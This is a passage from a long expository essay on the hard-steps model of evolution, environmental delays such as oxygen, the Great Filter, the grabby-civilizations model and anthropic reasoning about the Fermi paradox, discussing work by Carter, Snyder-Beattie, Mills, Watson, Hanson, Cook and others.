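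This sensitivity matters because the published figures do not match the stated prior, which caps the expected wait for each transition at 10^10 billion years. If two transitions are both at that cap, the chance of completing both is about 1 in 10^19, the lowest value possible under the prior. Yet the table puts 32 per cent of the weight for two transitions below 1 in 10^24. The published weights fit an upper bound nearer 10^20 billion years. A rough recalculation with the stated bound puts about 80 per cent of the weight for four transitions above 1 in 10^24, instead of the published 11 per cent. Intelligence would still be very rare, with well under 1 per cent of the weight on a success probability above 1 in 100, but the analysis would no longer suggest that we are probably alone in the observable universe.

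### What would change the result

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the prior by asking how low the upper bound would have to be to give a more optimistic answer. With four transitions, a tenth of the weight goes to success probabilities above 10 per cent only if the bound is lowered to about 16 billion years, and half does only if it is lowered to about 4 billion. With only life and intelligence in the model, the first figure is about 1,300 billion years. They consider such limits unreasonably strict when so little is known about how the transitions happened. A biologist who thinks complex cells would normally evolve within 10 billion years would not find a limit of that size strange, and the dates give no reason to reject either view.

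Changing the dates makes less difference. Evidence of complex cells 3 billion years ago would still be compatible with an expected wait of over 1,000 billion years. Evidence that life began within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would show that its origin was not extremely rare. Allowing for uncertainty in the dates also makes a high success probability more plausible. A model that includes only life and complex cells puts 16 per cent weight on a success probability above 1 in 100 if life could have taken up to 900 million years and complex cells between 800 million and 2.8 billion years.

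Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested a model in which the last transitions were impossible until the air held enough oxygen. The later steps then look faster, because they happened soon after they became possible, but over 60 per cent of the weight is still on success probabilities below 1 in 10^12. Switching to SIA has a much larger effect. SIA weights every combination of waiting times by its chance of producing observers, which removes the flat tail and leaves only combinations that make intelligence reasonably likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that this would greatly undermine their conclusion, but they set SIA aside because of what it implies about the size of the universe.

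Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall later extended the model in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* to include disasters that can undo a completed transition. If a disaster is likely to undo a transition soon after it happens, the planets where intelligence evolves will tend to be those where the next transition came quickly. A short gap between two transitions is then weaker evidence that the second was easy.

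A second independent case of one of the transitions, such as life unrelated to any known organism, would most clearly overturn the 2021 result. It would rule out extremely long waits for that transition, as the 40 or more origins of multicellular life already do for multicellularity. Evidence that Earth will stay habitable for far longer than expected would also overturn the result, as would the discovery of an easy chemical route to life or an easy biological route to complex cells, since the model predicts that explanations of both will continue to require extraordinary luck.

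Red dwarfs are small stars that can shine for a trillion years. Under the model, a window 200 times longer than Earth's multiplies the chance of completing *n* hard steps by about 200^n, or 40,000 for two steps. If planets around red dwarfs were as suitable as Earth, nearly all observers should live there. Because we orbit the Sun instead, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues expect these planets to be more than 10,000 times less suitable for complex life.

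They also accept that a different model could reverse their conclusion if it explained, without rare accidents, why complex cells, intelligence and the other transitions each took hundreds of millions of years or more. They think chance is the simpler explanation, but their calculation does not compare it with a detailed alternative in which the environment determined the timing.

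## Testing hard steps against rival explanations of the timing

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence normally evolves quickly because he could think of no particular reason why people should then have arrived 4 billion years late. In a February 2025 *Science Advances* paper, Mills and colleagues answer that geologists can suggest several reasons. For about nine tenths of Earth's history, for example, the air probably held too little oxygen to support people. Mills and colleagues propose that each major transition happened fairly quickly once the environment allowed it, in which case there may have been no hard steps. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a refutation of it.

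If changes in the oceans and atmosphere determined when humans could evolve, our late arrival is not evidence that we were lucky, and the success probability *p* could be high on any planet that changes as Earth did.

### How a common event can look unique

Lists of hard steps depend heavily on whether a transition happened only once, since one that happened many times cannot have been very improbable. But a probable transition can also look unique if only one example survives.

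Rival lineages may have died out. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found in 2006 that apparently unique innovations tend to be much older than repeated ones, and that lineages which evolve a repeated innovation are often tiny. Between half and three quarters of the cases he examined that had a fossil record contained five species or fewer, and lineages that small easily disappear without trace.

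Biologists know of two cases in which complex cells turned a free-living photosynthetic bacterium into a permanent part of themselves, though they long thought it had happened only once. The first, more than a billion years ago, led to over 500,000 species of land plants. Much the same thing happened 90 to 140 million years ago in an amoeba called *Paulinella*, which has three known photosynthetic species. Mills and colleagues point out that if *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would recognize its fossils as a second case.

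Another possibility is that the first lineage to succeed shut out the rest. Bacteria have evolved two ways of living on light, using different pigments. One is more efficient per unit of light and the other per unit of protein, so together they leave little room for a third. A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions that produced it. Life probably began without oxygen, and living things may have made a second origin impossible by adding oxygen to the air.

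These arguments weaken the evidence for hard steps, but they are not evidence that any step was easy. We would see a single example if a step was hard, or if it was easy but the first lineage to take it kept others from doing the same. The age pattern is also ambiguous, because almost nine tenths of Earth's history came before the Cambrian, so hard steps scattered at random would mostly be ancient too.

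### The five candidate steps

For each of their five candidate hard steps, Mills and colleagues looked for a condition that could have delayed it. Oxygen matters most for the last three. The air held almost none until the Great Oxidation Event, 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago.

| Candidate step | Condition it may have waited for | When Earth met the condition | When the step happened (billion years ago) |
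|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Oceans, and an end to sterilizing impacts | 4.5 to 3.9 billion years ago | Before 4.2 on a recent estimate; at least 3.5 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | Seas cooler than about 70°C | Disputed | 3.5 to 2.8 |
| Complex cells | 0.001 to 0.4 per cent of today's oxygen | By 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier | 3.0 to 1.7 |
| Animals | 0.1 to 1 per cent of today's oxygen | Disputed: shortly before animals, or hundreds of millions of years earlier | 0.6 |
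| Humans | 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen | About 0.4 billion years ago | Less than 0.001 |

The origin of life took little time on any account, so the argument is mainly about whether it happened only once. According to a 1983 estimate, life could have started at least ten times, with a single lineage surviving. The physicist Paul Davies, interviewed by the magazine Nautilus for *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), considers the origin of life the least certain step. Darwinian evolution produced the later steps, but nobody knows what process produced life, and Davies argues that nobody can estimate the odds of an unknown process.

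The case for a delay is weakest for photosynthesis. Some chemical evidence from ancient rocks suggests that the early seas were hotter than 70°C, about the highest temperature at which the bacteria responsible can grow today. But many climate models put the early climate between 0 and 40°C, a range in which heat would not have delayed them. Mills and colleagues suggest that the spread of land and fresh water may have mattered instead.

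Complex cells fit the proposal better. Kay and colleagues date the partnership that produced mitochondria to about 2.2 billion years ago, at the end of the Great Oxidation. But *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes newly reported Australian fossils from surroundings with little or no oxygen that may be complex cells, hundreds of millions of years older than any previously known. They were found with fossils of oxygen-producing bacteria. If such bacteria supplied enough oxygen locally, complex cells had less need to wait for the whole atmosphere to change. The origin of complex cells also may not have been unique, since some puzzling early fossils could come from separate mergers of simple cells that left no descendants.

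Whether oxygen explains when animals appeared depends on how much of it was in the air between about 2 and 0.6 billion years ago. If the lower estimates are right, animals appeared soon after there was enough oxygen for them to breathe, but if the higher ones are right, they could have appeared hundreds of millions of years sooner and something else delayed them. One experiment suggests that a little oxygen may limit the size of multicellular organisms more than having none. Researchers grew clusters of yeast cells with no oxygen, with 27 per cent of today's level and with 72 per cent. The clusters grew much larger with no oxygen and at 72 per cent, but stayed near their original size at 27 per cent. Yeast may be a poor guide, however, because the ancestors of animals probably had beating tails that could have driven oxygen-rich water through a colony.

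The estimate of how much oxygen humans need comes from the highest-altitude permanent settlements. Open fires need even more, about 88 per cent of today's level. Mills told Nautilus that people appeared quickly after these conditions arose, in this case within 400 million years. Mills and colleagues add that other species may have been close to human-level intelligence when humans took over the niche, and that humans may have helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction.

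The date alone cannot show that this last step was easy. Suppose the window for human-level intelligence opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years. The actual date is then only about 1.3 times as likely if the expected wait was 400 million years as it is if the expected wait was arbitrarily long. Even if waiting for oxygen accounts for most of Earth's history, the difficulty of the last step would still be unknown.

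### Was the oxygen itself a product of luck?

Carter had already argued in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* that the rise in oxygen resulted from one of the hard steps, through a mechanism he took from William Schopf. Oxygen from photosynthesis builds up only if some of the carbon in dead organisms is buried before it can recombine with the oxygen. On this view, sexual reproduction sped up evolution, more varied organisms spread into new habitats, and more carbon was buried in their remains. If sex was a hard step, then the rise in oxygen does not independently explain the delay.

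Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis existed, oxygen may have been bound to build up in the atmosphere eventually. Some researchers think this happened within about 100,000 years, while others think it took hundreds of millions of years, as Earth's interior cooled and volcanoes and the chemistry of the crust slowly changed. Some models produce the whole rise to modern levels without any further unlikely event.

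In the model that Horne, Goldblatt and Kump present in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, the earlier photosynthesis evolves, the longer the Great Oxidation takes to follow. This makes the date of the Great Oxidation depend less on when photosynthesis appeared, which helps the case for a planetary clock. But they also say that nobody yet knows what set the length of the delay.

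That leaves oxygen-producing photosynthesis itself, which requires a cell to join two light-harvesting systems and add a catalyst that splits water. Only one group of bacteria is known to have evolved it, and every alga and plant that releases oxygen got the ability, directly or indirectly, from that group. Andrew Watson considers it a good candidate for a hard step. But in a 2011 book, he and Tim Lenton speculated that the first such bacteria might have outcompeted any later rivals before those rivals had perfected the chemistry. The evidence does not show whether the single known origin is due to difficulty or competition.

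### Why would the delays match the Sun's lifetime?

If changes in a planet's environment determined when intelligence evolved, they could have taken 50 million years or 500 billion. On Earth they apparently took most of the habitable window, leaving about a billion years. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Robin Hanson grants that any one of the known transitions might have waited for the environment. But he argues that, without hard steps, it is a remarkable coincidence that the gaps between the transitions are roughly similar to one another and to the time remaining.

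How surprising the late arrival of intelligence is depends on what delay one expected. Suppose the delay is the same on every planet and was equally likely to have any order of magnitude between a million and 5.5 billion years. It would then have about an 8 per cent chance of taking up more than half of a 5.5-billion-year window. A single hard step would make such a late arrival 50 per cent likely, and four would make it 94 per cent likely. The late date would therefore favour hard steps over a fixed delay by between 6 and 12 to 1.

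However, geologists have reason to expect a narrower range, because a planet takes a long time to cool its interior or to lose enough hydrogen to space for oxygen to build up. If the shortest plausible delay is 500 million years, the chance of a late arrival rises to 29 per cent, and the advantage of hard steps shrinks to between about 2 to 1 and 3 to 1. The coincidence supports Carter, but not strongly enough to settle the matter.

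Mills and colleagues accept that oxygen might build up faster on some planets than it did on Earth, and too late or never on others, depending on the planet's mass, composition and orbit. If Earth's oxygen history was unusual, intelligence could be rare even if every biological step was easy. Mills and colleagues call the improbable events in such a history geologic hard steps.

### Putting the delays into the model

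The two explanations can be combined. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that evolution had to wait for the planet but keeps some of the steps hard. After certain steps, Watson adds a period during which the next one is impossible. If these periods last Δ years in total, the time left for luck is T − Δ, and the average arrival time on successful planets becomes

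Δ + (T − Δ) × n/(n + 1) = (nT + Δ)/(n + 1).

Watson puts about half a billion years between the first oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation, and at least a billion between the first complex cells and the upheavals that preceded animals. In Watson's account, fungi and algae slowly diversified during the second delay, formed partnerships such as lichens and spread over the land. They broke down rock, which drew carbon dioxide from the air and helped bring on ice ages that reached close to the equator. The ice may have confined life to small, isolated refuges, where cells that gave up their own reproduction for the good of a larger body were less likely to be exploited by cells that kept reproducing.

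If the window is 5.7 billion years and humans arrived 80 per cent of the way through, the best estimate of *n* without delays is 4. With 1.5 billion years of delay, it falls to about 2.7. Because one of the steps is the recent origin of humans, Watson concludes that there were probably only one or two others, with photosynthesis and complex cells as the most likely candidates.

By the same formula, the rival view needs 3.4 billion years of delay to bring the estimate down to a single hard step, and all 4.6 billion to remove hard steps altogether. Even a single hard step could make intelligence extremely rare. Geologists have good evidence for delays of the size Watson uses, but the longer ones require nearly every gap in the history of life to be a wait for the environment.

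Another reply concerns steps for which a delay explains little. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, keep two hard steps, the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to the pair Carter suggested in 1983. In the case of the genetic code, a cell needs molecular machinery to read its genes, but the genes contain the instructions for building that machinery. Neither is much use without the other, so a workable code, the machinery to read it and the feedback that keeps the two matched must all arise together. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that evolution approaching such a point is like a ball rolling along a narrow ridge, where almost any disturbance sends it down one side. This gives a reason why both steps might be hard, which Carter's model never did, but it does not give a waiting time for either.

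### Short-lived planets

Carter's argument treats the habitable window as roughly fixed and the pace of evolution as the main unknown. Simpson (2016), in *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life*, instead supposes that intelligence always takes about 4 billion years, while habitable periods vary enormously. Mars, for instance, seems to have kept its surface water only briefly. Observers can then arise only on the rare planets that stay habitable long enough, and if longer periods are steadily rarer, most of those planets will stay habitable only a little longer than necessary. Observers would therefore find themselves near the end of their planet's window even though evolution had needed no luck.

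In Simpson's example, the number of planets with a habitable period of *t* billion years falls off as t^−α once *t* exceeds 4. The average window that observers see is

4 × (α − 1)/(α − 2) billion years.

α has to be 6 to give 5 billion years, Simpson's figure for Earth. Planets that last at least 8 billion years would then be 32 times rarer than planets that last at least 4 billion.

This changes the outlook for planets we can observe today. If 99 in 100 habitable planets stay habitable for 10 million years and the other for 5 billion, and only the long-lived ones produce observers, then just 1 per cent of habitable planets ever do so. But about 83 per cent of the planets habitable at any given moment are long-lived ones that will produce observers if they have not already, because the others are habitable so briefly. For planets that stay habitable as long as Earth, *p* would be close to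 1.

Simpson also suggests why evolution might be slow but reliable. An observer needs a large brain and therefore a large body, and a human-sized animal is about sixteen orders of magnitude more massive than a microbe. The ancestors of the blue whale grew a thousandfold in 50 million years. Even at that exceptional rate, growing from microbial to human size would take more than 250 million years. Simpson fits the fossil record with a maximum size that doubles every 55 million years, and at that rate the increase would take about 2.9 billion years.

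Body size cannot fully explain the timing, because, as Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall note, animals have been large enough to carry a human-sized brain for hundreds of millions of years. Simpson's argument about habitable periods does not depend on size, but it requires long habitable periods to be rare. The brightening Sun will end Earth's habitable period, but smaller stars brighten far more slowly, so their planets could stay habitable for longer.

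### Why a yellow star?

The hard-steps model has trouble explaining why we orbit the Sun rather than a long-lived red dwarf. Red dwarfs outnumber stars like the Sun by roughly ten to one. If their planets were as suitable as Earth and stayed habitable 200 times as long, then with one hard step there would be 2,000 observers around red dwarfs for each one around a Sun-like star, and with four hard steps there would be 16 billion.

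A random observer has at least a 1 in 20 chance of living around a Sun-like star only if red dwarfs' planets are about 100 times less suitable than Earth, assuming one hard step, or more than 800 million times less suitable, assuming four. If the only obstacle to intelligence is a fixed delay, extra time after that delay doesn't make intelligence more likely. A random observer would then have a 1 in 11 chance of living around a Sun-like star even if red dwarfs' planets were as suitable as Earth, so our living around one would not be surprising enough to need an explanation.

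The test therefore favours fixed delays over many hard steps, unless something else makes red dwarfs' planets uninhabitable. For example, a planet could lose its atmosphere long before its star faded, or freeze over permanently.

The result also depends on the reference class. The universe is less than 14 billion years old, so most of the time available around red dwarfs is still to come. If the class includes only observers who have lived so far, a red dwarf's planet has had perhaps 10 billion years, compared with 5.5 billion for Earth. With four hard steps, it would then need to be only about six times less suitable than Earth.

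### Catastrophes and dead ends

Disasters that undo completed transitions would disturb the even spacing that Carter's model predicts. In one version of their model, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall assume six hard steps, each with an expected wait a thousand times the length of the habitable window. A catastrophe during either of the first two stages sends life back to the beginning. The researchers looked only at planets where all six steps succeeded in time.

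When catastrophes strike about 100 times per window, or once every 55 million years on Earth's scale, the first three steps happen close together, because slower planets lose their progress. The remaining steps spread out as usual, so the six steps look like four. An evolutionary dead end has a similar effect, because the right step has to happen before the wrong one makes it impossible.

If complex life is more fragile than simple life, hard steps come closer together towards the present. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall compare this pattern with the last 550 million years, which brought most animal groups, life on land, larger brains and language. The ordinary hard-steps model allows at most one or two hard steps in that period. Adding catastrophes to the model allows more, even if none struck Earth, because the risk alone removes planets where evolution is slower from the sample of planets with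 observers.

The extra steps make success even rarer. With the rates above, a vulnerable lineage has only about 1 chance in 100,000 of taking the next step before a catastrophe undoes the last one. Allowing for catastrophes also makes the theory harder to refute. Evenly spaced steps fit the ordinary version, and clustered or accelerating steps fit the version with catastrophes, so the spacing of steps in the fossil record becomes weaker evidence for or against the theory.

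Catastrophes might also explain the delay without hard steps. The neocatastrophism hypothesis holds that bursts of radiation from exploding stars and similar disasters kept setting life back across the galaxy until they became less frequent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall tested this with five fast transitions, which would produce intelligence within the window 97 per cent of the time without catastrophes. Adding catastrophes delayed the vulnerable transitions but left the protected ones early. On Earth, however, complex cells and the first animals took a very long time to evolve, even though they did so in the oceans, where such radiation does little harm. The fossil record also doesn't show big-brained land animals repeatedly evolving and being wiped out. Low oxygen is a better candidate explanation for the delay, because it could have held back life in the sea as well.

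### Observations that could separate the accounts

The most direct evidence against a hard step would be a second origin, such as unrelated life on Mars or ancient fossils from a separate merger that produced complex cells. Failing to find one on Earth would be much weaker evidence that the step was hard, because the record would look the same whether the surviving lineage shut out its rivals or was the only one to get lucky.

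Better measurements of ancient environments could show whether unsuitable conditions delayed the major evolutionary transitions. If each transition followed soon after its conditions were met, the case that environmental change set the timing would grow stronger. If there was enough oxygen for animals for a billion years before they appeared, a lack of oxygen would not explain why they appeared so late. Researchers need to establish what each transition required without relying on its date, or the test becomes circular.

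The sharpest disagreement is about planets around other stars. Mills and colleagues expect young Earth-like planets to have little oxygen in their atmospheres and older ones to have plenty. Watson expects that astronomers may find planets with microbes and little oxygen, but almost certainly none with an atmosphere like modern Earth's. Oxygen alone would not be conclusive, because some chemical processes produce it without life. Oxygen together with methane would be stronger evidence of life, because the two gases react with each other and something has to keep replacing them.

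Watson suggests that such a discovery might refute the hard-steps hypothesis. It would be strong evidence against photosynthesis being a hard step, but complex cells or human-level intelligence could still be hard. Repeated failures to find oxygen would also be limited evidence. If astronomers found no oxygen on twenty old, Earth-like planets known to have life, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 14 per cent of such planets develop it, but they could not tell whether the true figure was one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

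## Estimating how improbable intelligence was from the absence of visible civilizations

The dates of Earth's major transitions limit *n*, the number of hard steps, but provide almost no information about how small the success probability *p* is. Estimating *p* therefore requires evidence from beyond Earth, and the main evidence is that astronomers have found no sign of another civilization.

### The Great Filter

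The Great Filter is Hanson's name for everything that stands between dead matter and a civilization that spreads visibly through space. The barriers include having a suitable star system, starting life, evolving complex cells and big-brained animals, and surviving long enough to leave the home planet.

The argument starts from the last of these. Life on Earth has tended to spread wherever it could, and a few willing colonists are enough. Hanson therefore estimates a better than one in a thousand chance that, within a million years, our descendants will start spreading across the galaxy and beyond at close to the speed of light. They would probably change the places they reached, for instance by surrounding stars with solar collectors, and distant astronomers could see the changes. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) summarizes models by the physicist S. Jay Olson in which one ambitious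 civilization among hundreds of galaxies is enough to start such an expansion. Yet ordinary physics accounts well for the stars and galaxies that astronomers observe.

The chance that a given planet gives rise to a visible civilization is

(chance that the planet is suitable) × p × f,

where *f* is the chance that a civilization at our level goes on to expand visibly. If the visible universe has about 10^22 stars and none of them has produced such a civilization, the chance per star is probably not much more than 1 in 10^22. Hanson points out that this does not require a single miracle. Eleven barriers that each stopped 99 candidates in 100 would be enough.

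The absence of visible civilizations puts an upper limit only on the whole product. If *f*, the fraction of civilizations that expand, is one in a billion, *p* can be a billion times larger than if every civilization expanded.

### Whether the filter lies behind us or ahead

Hanson thinks most of the filter probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence. War or ecological collapse would have to destroy civilizations with extraordinary reliability to explain much of it. Even if only one in a million survived, 16 of the 22 orders of magnitude would still need another explanation. Hanson would regard the discovery of life that had evolved independently on Mars as bad news, because it would show that the early steps were easy, leaving more of the filter in later steps, including ones we have yet to take.

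SIA favours a filter ahead of us, because more civilizations then reach our stage. Katja Grace's *SIA Doomsday: The Filter Is Ahead* (2010) illustrates this with three possible worlds. Each world has three planets that could pass through three stages, with a civilization like ours at the middle stage, and a filter that stops two of the planets. The filter is equally likely to come before the first, second or third stage. SIA initially weights each world by counting every planet at every stage it reaches, which gives odds of 3 to 5 to 7. But we know we are at the middle stage, which one planet reaches if the filter comes before it and all three reach if the filter comes after it, so the odds become 1 to 1 to 3. With realistic numbers of planets, the odds would favour a late filter enormously.

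Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) finds the same effect in a detailed simulation, where SIA effectively divides the prior probability of each value of *f* by *f*. The effect can disappear if expanding civilizations simulate their own past, because a higher *f* then produces more simulated people in our situation. If they don't, someone who uses SIA can explain much of the empty sky with a small *f* and keep *p* fairly large.

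### Civilizations that expand visibly

Hanson and colleagues built a model to estimate how far apart visible civilizations are, which they call "grabby" civilizations. Each one expands in every direction at the same speed, visibly changes the space it controls and stops only when it meets another. No other grabby civilization can begin inside that space.

The model has three parameters. Two of them describe how often grabby civilizations begin. The chance that one would have begun in a galaxy-sized region by time *t* after the Big Bang, if no other had got there first, is

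(t/k)^n,

where *k* sets the overall rate and *n* comes from the hard steps. With *n* = 6, doubling the age of the universe makes the chance 64 times larger. A region full of planets follows roughly the same kind of power law as a single planet, though usually with a somewhat higher power, because new stars keep forming. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible. Watson's estimate of about 2.7 hard steps, which allows for environmental delays, would put *n* near the bottom of that range.

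They estimate *k* by assuming that the present date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is a typical date for a grabby civilization to begin, even if humans never become one. If such civilizations were much more common, they would have filled the universe before now, and if they were much rarer, most would begin far later.

Hanson and colleagues infer the third parameter, the speed of expansion, from the absence of visible civilizations, and conclude that it is more than half the speed of light. In their model, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we should see some of them as patches much larger than the full Moon. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after their first light does, so few observers see one before it arrives.

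Their main reason for believing in grabby civilizations is that humans otherwise seem to have arrived very early. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, and if intelligence requires several hard steps, it is far more likely to evolve on planets that stay habitable for longer. With six hard steps (*n* = 6), humans would be among roughly the first tenth of civilizations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for over a trillion years, humans would be in the first 1 per cent. Grabby civilizations would explain this early arrival, because once they fill the universe, no empty space is left for civilizations like ours to appear in, however long the remaining stars shine.

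The model predicts that each grabby civilization will eventually control between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, these civilizations would typically be about 0.4 to 2.5 billion light-years apart. Our descendants would meet another civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

### From spacing to a success rate

Some people have used a success rate of about 1 in 10^20 planets to correct estimates of the compute needed for AI. The figure comes from assuming one visible civilization per cube of space a billion light-years across and about 10^20 planets in each cube.

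The planet count is much too high. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the observable universe contains about 5 × 10^20 terrestrial planets. Its volume is about 420,000 such cubes, so the average is only about 10^15 planets per cube. The estimate counts distant galaxies as they were when their light left them, so the number today is higher, but far less than 100,000 times higher.

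A calculation from the number of galaxies gives a similar answer. Hanson and colleagues assume an average of 10^8 stars per galaxy, and Zackrisson and colleagues' figures imply roughly one terrestrial planet per star.

| Assumption | Terrestrial planets per visible civilization |
|---|---|
| One civilization per cubic billion light-years, with 10^20 planets in that volume | 10^20 |
| The same spacing, with Zackrisson and colleagues' planet count | About 10^15 |
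| One civilization per 10^5 to 3 × 10^7 galaxies | About 10^13 to 3 × 10^15 |
| No other visible civilization in the observable universe | Probably at least about 10^20 |

The figure of 1 in 10^20 therefore fits the older argument but does not follow from the grabby model. In the older argument, an empty sky means that no visible civilization has arisen anywhere we can see. Even then, the figure is only a rough limit, because many of the planets have had too little time to produce a civilization. Zackrisson and colleagues calculate that the average terrestrial planet in the observable universe, seen as it was when its light left, is only 1.7 billion years old.

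The two arguments' estimates differ by about five orders of magnitude because of a selection effect. In the older argument, an empty sky shows that visible civilizations are extremely rare. In the grabby model, they can be far more common because they expand too fast for most observers to see them.

Neither figure is *p*, and getting *p* from the grabby model's rate requires correcting for planets that were never suitable and civilizations that never expanded. Zackrisson and colleagues' most cautious count includes about 10^18 habitable planets around stars broadly like the Sun, or one terrestrial planet in 500. If only these can produce intelligence and every civilization expands, a rate of 1 in 10^15 terrestrial planets implies a *p* of about 1 in 2 trillion. If only one civilization in a thousand expands, *p* is about 1 in 2 billion.

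Hanson and colleagues show that a small *f* would affect the search for other civilizations. With *n* = 6, they calculate that more than 10,000 non-expanding civilizations must arise for every expanding one before we should expect even one other non-expanding civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. To expect one to be active there now, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million, assuming that each lasts a million years. An astronomer who expects to find another civilization in our galaxy should therefore think that civilizations like ours almost never expand.

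The assumed expansion speed also matters a lot. Halving it halves the distance between civilizations, so each has an eighth as many planets. But the calculation depends most on the assumption that grabby civilizations are about to fill the universe, which would make our date typical. If no such civilizations exist, we cannot use our date to estimate how often they arise.

### Do the civilizations exist?

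Cook tested that assumption by treating the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, the speed of expansion and four other quantities as unknown. Cook then updated on the date humans appeared, Earth's place in its habitable window and the absence of visible civilizations, using three priors for the number of hard steps.

Cook found that under SIA, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was below 0.1 per cent with every prior. Under SSA, with a reference class of civilizations that have not yet expanded, it was 64, 85 or 92 per cent, depending on the prior. Hanson and colleagues had implicitly used SSA with the same reference class to argue that grabby civilizations exist, so Cook's results contradict theirs.

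Cook attributes the difference to a change of reference class in Hanson and colleagues' argument. When they estimate the number of hard steps, they compare us with observers on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth. When they argue that we are early, they compare us with all civilizations, including any on planets that last trillions of years. Using either class throughout weakens their case. Among civilizations on planets like Earth, we are not especially early, because most of those planets' stars will have formed and died within about 50 billion years. If we compare ourselves with all civilizations and long-lived planets are habitable, the date of our arrival favours a single hard step, which makes arriving this early less surprising.

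SSA also allows the simpler solution that planets around long-lived stars are rarely habitable. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. Many of the problems with these planets, such as intense flares, might matter little to life in a deep ocean. Cook's result depends on whether these planets are habitable. With broad, even priors and at least some planets habitable for 30 billion years or more, the chance that we are alone falls to 59 per cent, or to 40 per cent if we might have overlooked civilizations that are already visible.

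Cook's objection is convincing, because an argument that relies on SSA should not change its reference class halfway through. The model still describes what the universe would be like if grabby civilizations existed, but the objection removes much of the reason to think they do. Someone who uses SSA then has an upper limit on the product of *p* and *f* but no lower limit on *p*.

SIA leads to a much higher *p*. The scenario that best predicted our observations in Cook's simulation had five hard steps, with a typical expected waiting time of 75 billion years each, and 1.5 billion years of delays. The hard-steps formula gives a *p* of about 1 in 300 million for this scenario over a window of 5.5 billion years. In this scenario, about 7,000 grabby civilizations would arise in a volume the size of the observable universe. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, Olson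 (2020) called the rate at which expanding civilizations appear "radically uncertain" before any anthropic reasoning, and also derived predictions from SIA.

### Could we have missed them?

The most direct evidence that visible civilizations are absent is a search, cited by Cook, of about 100,000 galaxies for the waste heat of civilizations using most of their galaxy's starlight. It found none using more than 85 per cent. If each galaxy has as many terrestrial planets as the Milky Way, roughly 6 × 10^10, the search covered about 6 × 10^15 planets. Finding nothing would then support, with 95 per cent confidence, the conclusion that fewer than about 1 in 2 × 10^15 terrestrial planets produce such a civilization. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10^20 requires assuming that astronomers would also have noticed such civilizations in all the other galaxies they can observe.

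*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space without producing a conspicuous frontier, which would make an empty sky much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) suggests that civilizations might hide because an attacker moving at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as any warning. Hanson replied to earlier proposals of this kind that nearly every civilization would have to make the same choice, since a single conspicuous one could be visible across a vast region. That is a strong objection to hiding as a general policy, but it has less force if the most efficient technology happens to be hard to see.

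Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility. If the changes are subtle but we would still notice that we were living inside a grabby civilization's territory, most of the model still holds. The empty sky would no longer be evidence that expansion is fast, and astronomers could look for faint circular borders on the sky. If we would not notice even from inside, we could no longer base the estimate on our date and location. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* treats the criticism of the grabby model as a warning against building in too many contestable assumptions, and deliberately keeps its own model of expansion simple.

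### When the barriers themselves are uncertain

The absence of visible civilizations seems paradoxical mainly to people who expected many. That expectation often comes from putting a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, replaced the guesses with ranges that reflect current scientific uncertainty, which for some factors spans many orders of magnitude. They found a substantial chance, before considering the absence of visible civilizations, that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe. Cook puts the figure from their analysis at 38 per cent.

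This can happen even when the expected number of civilizations is huge. Suppose there are 10^20 planets, and the chance that any given planet produces a visible civilization is equally likely to have any order of magnitude between 1 and 10^-40. The expected number of visible civilizations is then about 10^18, because the highest chances in the range contribute almost all of the average. Yet there is a 50% probability that the chance per planet is below 1 in 10^20, in which case there would probably be no visible civilizations.

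Seeing no other civilizations then rules out most of the upper half of the range and barely affects the lower half, so the median falls from 10^-20 to about 10^-30. If the range had extended to 10^-200, the median after the same observation would be about 10^-110.

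## Checking against the independent evolution of complex cognition

The absence of visible civilizations puts an upper bound on how often planets produce them, but it cannot show which part of the path is improbable. Other clever animals can help show this, because octopuses, crows, elephants and dolphins all evolved complex cognition separately from our ancestors, and people could exist on a planet without any of them.

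### Why other lineages count as evidence

Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Observers could exist without it, so finding it on Earth favours the hypothesis that it evolves on all planets with observers over the hypothesis that it evolves on 1 per cent of them, by 100 to 1. Under SSA, crows are evidence of the same kind. Suppose a planet with observers has a nine in ten chance of also having a separate lineage as clever as crows under one hypothesis, and a one in a million chance under another. Seeing crows then shifts the odds towards the first hypothesis by a factor of 900,000.

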